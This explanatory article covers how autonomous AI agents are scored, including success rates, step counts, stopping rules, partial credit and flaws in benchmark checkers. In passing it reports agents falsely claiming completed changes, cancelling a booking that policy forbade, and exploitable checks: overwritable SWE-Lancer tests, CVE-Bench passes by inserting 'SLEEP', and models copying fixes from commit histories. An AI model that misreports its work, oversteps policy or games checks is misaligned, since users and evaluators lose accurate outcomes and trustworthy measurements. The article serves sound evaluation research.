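# Task success rate and steps per task as measures of autonomous agent performance

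## What is being measured when an autonomous agent is scored?

An autonomous AI agent pursues a goal by choosing actions, seeing their results and choosing again, without human help while it works. Most agents in current research combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that lets the model operate a website, a desktop computer, a phone or a company's records. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with fixed scoring rules, and usually report the share of tasks the agent completes and the number of steps it takes. According to ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, an introduction to the field, most agent benchmarks use the share of completed tasks as their main metric, while step counts are among the auxiliary measures of efficiency.

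### One run, from request to verdict

Suppose a customer of an online shop has moved house and asks the shop's support agent to send a pending order to the new address, confirming the change in the same message. The agent cannot open the shop's database directly. It has a written policy on what the shop allows and a set of tools, which are small programs that each read or change one kind of record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop of this kind with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, so no human takes part.

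The agent reads the request, calls the tool that returns the customer's record, and finds the order number there. It then calls a second tool to look up the order. The status is "pending", so the policy permits a change. The agent calls a third tool to replace the old address with the new one, sends the customer a message saying that the change has gone through, and stops. If each tool call and each message counts as one step, this run took four steps.

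A *task* is a goal together with a starting state (here, the contents of the database), a set of permitted actions and a rule for deciding success. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from the instruction until the agent stops or is stopped. A *step* is one unit of agent activity as a given benchmark counts it, and the units differ. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web interfaces, a single step of one browser tool can include up to four actions. Some agents never stop on their own and might look up the same order again and again, so benchmarks set a *step limit* and end the run when the agent reaches it. *OS-Symphony* (2026) allowed 100 steps per task on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop-computer work.

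After the run, a *checker* determines whether the agent succeeded. The checker can be a program, a test suite, a language model or a person. In τ-bench, it is a program that compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced and looks for any required information in the agent's replies. It doesn't check what the agent looks up along the way.

The agent is scored on the final state of the database, not on what it claims to have done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. *τ-Voice* (2026), a spoken version of the shop benchmark, describes a run with a similar false claim. The customer needed a new address on two pending orders and on the customer profile, plus an exchange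 of one item. The agent updated only the profile but told the customer that it had updated the orders too. It also never made the exchange. The run failed because the agent had made only one of the four required changes.

Some tasks require the agent to leave the records unchanged. *MANTRA* (2026) includes a task in which the user requests an address change in a single message. The agent passes the check only if it looks up the order and then does not call the tool that changes the address.

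*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reproduces the log of another failed address change. The agent took ten steps, and the run ended without hitting a limit. The database check failed because the order's address, the customer's address and an item swap were all missing or wrong. A separate check on what the agent told the customer passed. The run contributes only a 0 to the success rate and a 10 to steps per task.

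### From single runs to averages

Number the runs from 1 to $R$. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the checker accepts run $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $t_i$ be the number of steps in that run. The success rate is

$$p = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} s_i = \frac{\text{successful runs}}{\text{all runs}}.$$

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had a success rate of about 61% in the simulated shop. The definition gives no credit for unfinished work. *See-Control* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a smartphone with a robotic arm, counts a task as a success only when the agent completes every part of the instruction. Under this kind of rule, the agent that made one of the four changes scores the same as an agent that made none.

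When some tasks get more runs than others, the overall success rate depends on how the runs are weighted. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs on an easy task and in neither of two runs on a hard one. Pooling the runs gives 9/12, or 75%. Averaging within each task before averaging across tasks gives 45%. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) averages within each task first, because some of its tasks came in more variations than others and would otherwise have dominated the result.

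Mean steps per task comes in two forms. One averages over all runs, the other over successful runs only:

$$\bar t_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} t_i, \qquad \bar t_{\text{succ}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

If $\bar t_{\text{fail}}$ is the mean over failed runs, the two are related by

$$\bar t_{\text{all}} = p\,\bar t_{\text{succ}} + (1-p)\,\bar t_{\text{fail}}.$$

The average number of steps over all runs depends on how the agent fails. If six of ten runs succeed in 10 steps each and the other four continue to a limit of 30 steps, the overall mean is 18. If those four stop after 3 steps instead, the mean is 7.2, even though the successful runs are the same in both cases.

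Whether failed runs tend to be long or short depends on the agent. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, an agent using Anthropic's Claude 4.6 averaged 80.1 steps on the tasks it failed, compared with 75.9 on all tasks. In the *OS-Symphony* experiments, most successful runs and most failed runs ended within the first 15 of the 100 steps available. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, includes failed runs in its step average and warns that a low average does not by itself show efficiency, since a failed run can end early.

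One response is to leave failed runs out of the average, as *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) does for cost, which it measures in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510, and the paper argues that averaging the two together "produces a figure that describes neither". It therefore reports the cost of completed runs, the completion rate, and the cost of failed runs separately.

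But averaging steps over only the successful runs can also mislead, because the average may cover different tasks for each agent. Suppose one agent solves five easy tasks in 8 steps each and fails five hard ones. A better agent solves the same five in 8 steps each and the hard five in 24 each. Its average over successes is 16 steps, twice the weaker agent's, even though it was just as fast on the tasks both solved.

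The distortion can also lower the mean step count. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira added a memory and a self-correction module to an existing agent and tested it on ScienceWorld, a text-based game of elementary science tasks. The success rate rose from 23.99% to 43.17%, and mean steps per success fell from 24.48 to 19.33. They interpret the drop as the agent needing fewer steps when it succeeds. That may be right, but scores improved by 38.7% on the tasks with the shortest solutions and by only 10.0% on those of medium length. If many of the new successes were short tasks, the mean would have fallen somewhat even if the agent had become no more efficient on any given task.

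It helps to report averages over both all tasks and successful tasks alone. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for running time on phone tasks. Over all tasks, an agent that could only operate the screen took an average of 202 seconds per task, and a rival, MobileClaw, took 172. Over successful tasks alone, both averaged 146 seconds. By the identity above, the 30-second difference must come from the failures, either from how many there were or from how long they lasted.

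### Why these two numbers, and what else people record

Neither success rate nor step count requires a person to read what the agent did. Yao and colleagues first ran each shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and inspected every task with a low success rate, looking for instructions that allowed more than one correct final database. They could then compare databases instead of relying on human judgments, which they describe as subjective and noisy. Anthropic likewise describes code-based checks as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and human grading as expensive and slow, though it adds that code can reject valid solutions that do not match the expected pattern. Counting steps takes even less work, since the software that runs the agent's loop can count them.

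The savings matter at the scale of current testing. ICLR Blogposts cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents under standard conditions and made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. At five minutes per run, a person would have needed around 1,800 hours to judge them all.

The two numbers also apply to agents of any design. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *OS Agents*, a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, note that evaluators can compare each action with a predefined path, but that a task may have several valid paths. A check on the final state avoids the difficulty. Li and colleagues could therefore put four quite different phone agents through the same 124 tasks:

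| Agent | How it operates the phone | Success rate | Mean steps, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | Screen only | 37.1% | 37 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | Model used directly, without added tools | 62.1% | 24 |
| MobileClaw | Mobile tools | 62.1% | 28 |
| PhoneHarness | Commands, tools and screen | 75.0% | 23 |

The success rates here are easier to compare than the step counts, since one typed command can replace a long series of taps.

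Other measures cover what success rate and step count leave out. Hu and colleagues list two for the resources an agent uses, the fees for calling a model and peak memory use. Step count can also be a poor guide to time. In *ComponentBench*, the most step-efficient ways of operating a page took about as many steps as a person at the median, but even the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long.

Partial credit accounts for the agent that made one change out of four. *See-Control* computes a completion rate from the steps that the agent completed successfully and the number that a person needs for the whole task. Measures of path quality also judge each step of the run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers 305 desktop tasks, each divided into 9.2 subgoals on average, and human annotators rated each step for progress. About 60% of steps advanced a subgoal, and agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals. This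 method is far more informative than a pass or a fail, but it requires the human labor that automatic checks were meant to save. Other scores combine success and steps in a single figure, including one from a very old example in the field.

### A goal and its measure

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. A plausible measure of its performance is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. But they add in a footnote that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again.

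The robot in this story is working correctly, because it maximizes the measure its designers gave it. They wanted a clean floor, but the amount of dirt collected tracks cleanliness only as long as the robot cannot add dirt. The later edition suggests awarding a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. It advises designers to base the measure on what they want in the environment rather than on how they think the agent should behave. It also rules out letting the agent score itself, because the agent could reach a perfect score by deluding itself about its performance.

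The details of a measure determine which tricks raise an agent's score. *The Vacuum World*, a program that simulates the example, awards 100 points for each piece of dirt the robot is holding at the end and subtracts one point for each step. Dumping a load and collecting it again would therefore lower the score because of the extra steps, but carrying in new dirt would still raise it.

Weighing the dirt a cleaning robot collects is, according to Russell and Norvig, less work than judging how clean the floor is. Designers of agent benchmarks face the same trade-off. When an agent changes a delivery address, the shop wants the parcel to reach the right door, but the benchmark's checker compares entries in a database. This is closer to inspecting the floor than to weighing the dirt, because an agent would gain nothing by changing the address back and forth fifty times. However, the checker covers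 only the shop's records, so a courier could deliver to the wrong house without altering the score. The step count is even further from what anyone wants, since a robot that never left its dock would have the lowest count. It stands in for how soon the customer gets the change and how cheaply the shop makes it.

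## What has to be true for an unaided run to count as a success?

A run on the shop benchmark counts as a success if the final database is correct and the agent has given the customer all the required information. Other benchmarks use different criteria, so the same success rate on two benchmarks can mean quite different things.

### Four kinds of criterion

The most common rule for agents that change records is that the records must end up in a required state. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The booking starts with an empty list of special requests and an open support ticket. For the run to succeed, the list must end up containing the preference, and the ticket must be solved with the right resolution recorded. As in the shop benchmark, the agent may take any route to that state.

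Some of what the guest needs never appears in the records. The agent has to tell the guest that the hotel cannot guarantee the room, so a language model checks only whether the agent's reply mentions that the preference is subject to availability.

When the user wants information, success means a correct answer. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, compares the agent's answer with one that its designers supplied. If a benchmark checked only that the answer included the right value, an agent asked for a price could pass by listing every plausible one. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in low-resource languages, therefore accepts an answer only if it contains an expected value and none of the alternatives that the task excludes.

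A programming run usually counts as a success if the code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 software-engineering tasks, as a benchmark that uses this criterion. Tests check what the code does, so two very different fixes can both pass.

Many tasks have several requirements, and LoWAgent passes a task only if every check passes. The checks can cover records that must exist, records that must not, and the page on which the agent finishes. If the request implies that nothing else should change, the checker also looks for unintended changes.

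A benchmark's success rule can also change between releases. τ²-bench is the successor to the shop benchmark, with airline, retail and telecom tasks, and *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares two of its releases. In version 0.2.0, from October 2025, a retail run passed if the database was right and the agent had given any required output. In version 1.0.0, from March 2026, 112 of the 114 retail tasks are set to combine the database check with a language model's judgement of written statements, but only 40 tasks contain any such statements. The newer release also changed the correct actions or the customer's story in some tasks while keeping their identifiers. Retail scores from the two releases are therefore not comparable.

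### Stopping at the right moment

Checking the end state requires knowing when the run has ended. Research on navigation, in which an agent follows written directions through a simulated building, has addressed this most explicitly. In some early experiments, a run ended and counted as a success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended against this because an agent can stumble upon the goal without recognizing it. They proposed a special action, DONE, for the agent to declare that it has finished. The evaluator judges the agent's position at that moment, and a run without the signal fails even if it ends right beside the goal.

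An agent that walks through the goal and out the other side therefore fails. To see how often this happens, researchers also report an *oracle success rate*, which counts every run that came close enough at any point. Let $d_i(t)$ be the distance to the goal after step $t$ of run $i$, let $T_i$ be its last step, and let $d^*$ be the permitted distance, typically 3 meters. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, define the two rates in effect as

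$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[d_i(T_i) \le d^*\big], \qquad \text{OSR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\min_t d_i(t) \le d^*\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The oracle rate can never be the lower of the two, and the difference is the share of runs that entered the goal zone and left again. Wang and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that an agent has trouble learning when to stop.

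The oracle success rate, which counts runs that reach the goal at any point, and the success rate, which counts runs that finish there, can move in opposite directions. In *C2Nav* (2026), a navigation system reached the goal zone in 41 of 100 runs and finished there in 31. Without one of its components, it reached the zone in 43 runs but finished there in only 26. A high oracle rate may also reflect only how much ground the agent covered, since an agent that searched every room would eventually pass the goal. One of the weaker systems in *Structure over Reasoning* (2026) had an oracle success rate of 79.08%, but almost none of those runs counted as successes.

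The formula for the ordinary success rate hides a further choice. It uses the agent's last position, whether the agent chose to stop there or ran out of steps. Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, separated the two cases in 50 runs with a limit of 100 steps:

| What counts as success | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered the goal zone at any point | 31 | 62% |
| The agent was in the goal zone when the run ended | 26 | 52% |
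| The agent stopped in the goal zone | 18 | 36% |

In eight runs, the agent happened to be in the right place when it reached the step limit. One of these ended 0.68 meters from the goal while the agent was still trying to move forward. The headline success rate is 52%, but it would be 36% under the DONE rule. Some of the shortfall may be due to the surrounding software rather than the model, because the software checked each proposed stop before accepting it.

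The gap also misses agents that stop too soon. In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained a small navigation model with an oracle success rate of 62.2% and a success rate of 53.6%, a gap of 8.6 points. They then kept the model's route-finding but replaced its stopping decisions with perfect ones, ending each run once the agent was within 1.5 meters of the goal. The success rate rose by 18.9 points to 72.5%. At least ten of those points must come from runs in which the agent had originally stopped before reaching the goal zone. So although a large gap indicates bad stopping, an agent with a small gap may also stop badly. Making the agent more reluctant to stop did not fix this, as the success rate stayed between 51.6% and 53.3% across a wide range of stopping thresholds.

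*SCOPER* (2026) extends the idea to agents that also handle objects. It counts failed runs in which every goal condition held at some step, including those in which the agent later undid its own work. It leaves out runs that stopped early, since a recording can't show whether the agent would have finished. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), giving up too soon is the main failure in the telecom customer service tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent talks a customer through repairing their own device.

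### When the right outcome is no change

Some requests should not be carried out at all. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway and ended the conversation politely. The run failed because the correct final database still contained the reservation. Im sorts runs by whether the task called for a change to the records and whether the agent made one:

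| | Agent changed the records | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

With two OpenAI models from 2025 and no added safeguards, premature commitments made up 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. The labels are coarse, since "correct action" covers any run where the agent changed something when the task called for a change, even if it made the wrong change.

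"Correct refusal" is the hardest of the four to score, because the database is unchanged whether an agent crashed on its first step or read the policy and declined. That is why an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports. Benchmarks can require a written answer as well as inaction. LoWAgent requires the answer "N/A" on an unachievable task, and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) requires the agent to identify what is blocking it.

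*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks so that an agent can't succeed by refusing everything. The tasks in each pair share a simulated environment and differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or a contradictory record. The agent should act on one and hold back on the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $q$ gets both right with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%.

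Holding back means refusing or asking for clarification, so silently stopping does not count. None of the 17 models tested, all older than today's best, got more than 59.5% of pairs right. On average they passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. A benchmark with only feasible tasks would not have measured the second, weaker result. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no harmful action but never said that it was holding back. Scoring these runs as zero is debatable, but giving them partial credit barely changed the models' ranking.

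The designers also have to know that a task meant to be impossible actually is. WebArena's unachievable tasks lack the necessary evidence, user permissions or website functions. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) starts from tasks that agents have solved, finds the tools that every successful run used, and removes them. This is easy to automate, but the task could still be solvable in a way that no earlier run used. If the task is impossible, any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out.

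Even people who read the whole record can disagree about what the agent should have done. In Im's study, two annotators independently judged whether the agent was right to change the records or leave them alone in each of 120 runs, and they agreed on only 75% of the runs.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

If each change were worth a quarter of a point, the agent that made one of the four requested changes would get 0.25 instead of 0. *See-Control*, the smartphone benchmark, reports a completion rate alongside its success rate:

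$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{steps the agent completed successfully}}{\text{steps a person needs}}.$$

Suppose a person needs eight steps to find a photo and send it to a friend. An agent gets the first six right and then picks the wrong contact. The run's success score is 0, and its completion rate is 6/8, or 0.75.

The gap between the average share of requirements met and the success rate widens as tasks get longer. If a task has $k$ requirements and the agent meets each with probability $q$, independently of the others, it meets a share $q$ of them on average but succeeds with probability $q^k$. An agent that meets 90% of requirements would finish 66% of tasks with four requirements and 35% of tasks with ten. Real errors are rarely independent, but the gap should still widen with task length. An agent can therefore do most things right and still have a low success rate on long tasks. Improving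 from 80% to 90% per requirement would raise its success rate on the ten-requirement tasks from 11% to 35%.

Partial credit has its own problems. The See-Control formula has no upper limit, so if every correct step counts, an agent that finishes the eight-step task in ten steps has a completion rate of 1.25. A more serious problem is that completing part of a task can leave the user worse off than doing nothing. Liu and colleagues observed agents that, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next departure, canceled first and then found no suitable seat. Equal credit for each part would give these agents 0.5 for leaving the traveler with no flight, while an agent that checked availability first and left the booking alone would get 0. The all-or-nothing rule is harsh, but it would give both agents 0.

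### How unaided is an unaided run?

No person takes part in a τ²-bench run, but a simulated customer answers the agent's questions and, in the telecom tasks, carries out part of the repair. Microsoft's simulated hotel guest gives the booking reference and room preference only when the agent asks, so asking is part of the task. It would make little sense to count these questions as a lapse in autonomy, since no agent could otherwise know which room the guest wants.

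In other benchmarks, asking a question can make the agent fail. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) considers an agent that lacks a required detail and can either ask or guess. Asking uses up turns and may leave the task unfinished, while a guess may be right, so guessing does at least as well under most current scoring rules. That is true if nobody answers. If a simulated user does, asking is better whenever the agent is more likely to succeed with the answer than to guess correctly, and a detail such as a booking reference is almost impossible to guess. AgentAbstain counts a clarifying question as the correct end of a run when the instruction is ambiguous, so the same question can be a necessary step, a failure or a complete success, depending on the benchmark.

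A company may want a person to approve every large refund, however good the agent is. The customer in the first example gave her approval in advance by confirming the address change in her request. In a rescue, by contrast, an operator corrects the agent's mistake, which makes it the clearest case of an aided run.

AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose to put all of this into one number, the Autonomy Index:

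$$\text{AIx} = 1 - \frac{\text{human interventions}}{\text{total task steps}}.$$

Their example is a financial audit of 50 steps in which people intervene five times, for an index of 0.90. If the agent opened every document twice and took 100 steps over the same audit, still with five interventions, the index would rise to 0.95. An efficient agent that needed only three interventions in 25 steps would get 0.88, the lowest of the three, despite interrupting people least. An agent can bring the index arbitrarily close to 1 by adding steps that need no intervention.

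The definition can avoid this flaw, because an appendix has independent reviewers divide each task into steps using a standard rubric. If they set the number of steps before the run and use it for every agent, an agent gains nothing by adding unnecessary steps. The flaw appears when the denominator is the number of steps the agent actually took, which software logs automatically.

Even with a fixed denominator, the numerator would still be a problem. AlShikh and colleagues count clarification requests, approvals and error corrections equally, so five sensible questions lower the index as much as five error corrections. An operator who takes over and finishes the audit might count as one intervention. The index also does not depend on the outcome, so an agent that asks nothing and gets the audit wrong scores a perfect 1 if nobody steps in. The paper reports averages between 0.85 and 0.93 for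 four types of agent, but these results cannot show how much the problems matter in practice because the data came from a simulation with preset performance levels rather than from working agents.

A simpler method is to report success with and without operator help, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks alone and another 25 after an operator corrects it, its unaided success rate is 60% and its assisted success rate is 85%.

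## How far can the checks that decide success be trusted?

A success rate is the share of runs that the checker accepted, and checkers make mistakes. A *false pass* is a failed run that the checker accepts, and a *false fail* is a successful run that it rejects. Sometimes the checker works properly but the task is flawed, because nobody could complete it or because an agent can avoid the hard part.

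*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A task has *task validity* if agents can solve it exactly when they have the ability being tested. A check has *outcome validity* if it passes a run exactly when the agent did the task. Suppose a shop wants to test whether an agent can search for a customer's order. The task lacks task validity if the order is missing from the database, because a capable agent will fail, or if the request includes the order number, because an agent that cannot search will succeed. The check lacks outcome validity if the agent finds the order but the checker rejects its reply for saying "No. 4417" instead of "#4417".

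Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks the do-nothing agent passed, the user requests something an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In the retail set, 6% of tasks are of this kind.

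The task is bad if its goal is to leave the ticket alone, because the silent agent did that without knowing any airline rules. If the goal is to tell the customer that the rules forbid the change, the check is bad, because it passed an agent that never did so. The newer release of τ²-bench partly addresses this problem by also checking written statements in some retail tasks.

### Matching text and comparing records

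The simplest checkers compare the agent's final reply with a stored answer. Exact matching requires the two to be identical, so it rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. Substring matching accepts any reply that contains the stored answer, so if the stored answer is "$40", it accepts "the refund is not $40". WebArena uses substring matching for 176 tasks and exact matching for 45, according to *Surfer 2* (2025). In τ-bench, 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks search the reply for text from the database, and an agent could pass them by printing the whole database.

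A checker that compares the final records with expected values can give the wrong result if those values omit a valid alternative, if a trivial change can produce them, or if the checker can no longer find the field it should read. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks broke because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

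In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all the runs the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
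| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. WebArena's checker failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. One OSWorld task called for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench relies on the open web, where agents ran into dead search engines and tests meant to keep out bots. WorkArena, which checks specific records in a business software system, had no errors in 24 runs, but with so few runs its true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

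Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed the failures of a GPT-5.5 agent run on all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena. In each of four configurations, human reviewers found 9 to 14 successes that the checker had missed, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The errors also distorted the comparison between step limits. When the agent had a memory module and no written guidance, the checker accepted 49 runs under a 15-step limit but only 43 under a 25-step limit, suggesting that extra steps made the agent worse. After human correction, the counts were 58 and 57. One common error was rejecting a run in which the agent reached a valid result but then stopped or answered in a way the checker did not allow for.

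The same checks can produce both false fails and false passes, so these findings don't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues, who concluded that WebArena's checks overestimate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Both audits covered only failures, so they could find false fails but not false passes. Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to pass without doing the work. They found that WebArena ignores irrelevant text in a reply and that its language-model judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A".

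Several groups have since repaired WebArena. *Surfer 2* corrected wrong labels on 71 tasks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a separate release, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and answers, checks that always give the same verdict on the same run, and numbered versions. A "WebArena score" can now refer to any of several sets of tasks and answers.

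Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause if a guess about its contents is right, and then measures the delay. To detect this attack, the benchmark searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, without checking that the database had executed it. An agent could therefore pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Another check tested whether the application had contacted a forbidden server, but an agent could pass by contacting that server directly. Blocking direct contact lowered success rates by 10%.

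### Running tests on code

In SWE-bench, the agent receives a code repository and a description of a problem, and writes a patch. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The *fail-to-pass* tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after that fix, and should still pass. A run succeeds only if every test passes.

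Because programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, a different fix that works equally well may fail them. In one task from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, the tests import a function that the original programmer named `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentions it. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. The tests for a task from the mathematics library sympy cover too much. They check all three bugs that the original fix dealt with, but the description mentions only one.

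Tests can also cover too little. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, tested each program on random numbers but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. It overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could substitute a test that always passes and score 100% without solving any task. Even good tests check only what the code does, so project maintainers would reject many patches that pass, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports.

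OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of these were still flawed. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the 362 tasks outside the audit.

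An agent that solved every sound task and none of those 82 would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so much of the remaining room for improvement may not have been real. Yet some models solved flawed tasks, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions for some tasks. This is a failure of task validity, since a model can pass by remembering the answer. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports its own results.

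OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that people prepared the software environment for each task, rewrote the description and checked the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human judgment classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate group of engineers classed 249 as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

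Leaving aside the broken tasks whose tests were too lenient, about a quarter of the benchmark had unreasonably strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions. An agent that did sound work on every task should therefore have scored around 75%, but the best model reached 80.3%. Some models must have guessed, remembered or looked up details that the descriptions left out. The ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

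According to the software company Morph, Scale released a second version with 642 validated tasks on September 22, 2026. That is only 89 fewer than the original public set, so unless Scale repaired or replaced many tasks, the new version still includes some that OpenAI flagged.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) concludes from cases like these that a single human review before release is not enough. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, is an example of continued maintenance. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how one AI agent collected evidence about each task and another looked for defects and proposed repairs. The maintainers then reviewed the proposals and released the accepted repairs as version 2.1. The defects included memory and disk limits that were too tight for some tasks.

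### Asking a language model to judge

Many tasks on live websites have no stored answer, because prices and pages change. For these tasks, researchers give a language model the task, the agent's actions or screenshots, and sometimes its final message, and ask it whether the agent succeeded. WebVoyager, a benchmark on 15 live websites, works this way. By early 2025, the reported success rates of several agents on it were near 90%.

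Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted these results in *An Illusion of Progress?* and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements. The best of the six agents tested, OpenAI's Operator, succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks, and four of the others succeeded on about 30%. All six are well behind today's agents.

To see how hard the tasks were, Xue and colleagues also wrote a very simple agent that types a query into Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 sampled tasks from the new benchmark. About half of WebVoyager's tasks therefore do not require an agent to operate a website. In the main comparison, the researchers told agents not to use Google.

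WebVoyager's judge was also a source of error because it sees the agent's final message, in which agents often claimed things that had not happened. The drop from 90% to 61% therefore reflects harder tasks, the removal of a shortcut and stricter checking, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Xue and colleagues built a judge, WebJudge, that ignores the agent's final message. A language model first lists the key requirements of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. In separate calls, it then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and decides the outcome from the requirements, the highest-scoring screenshots and the list of actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 percentage points on average.

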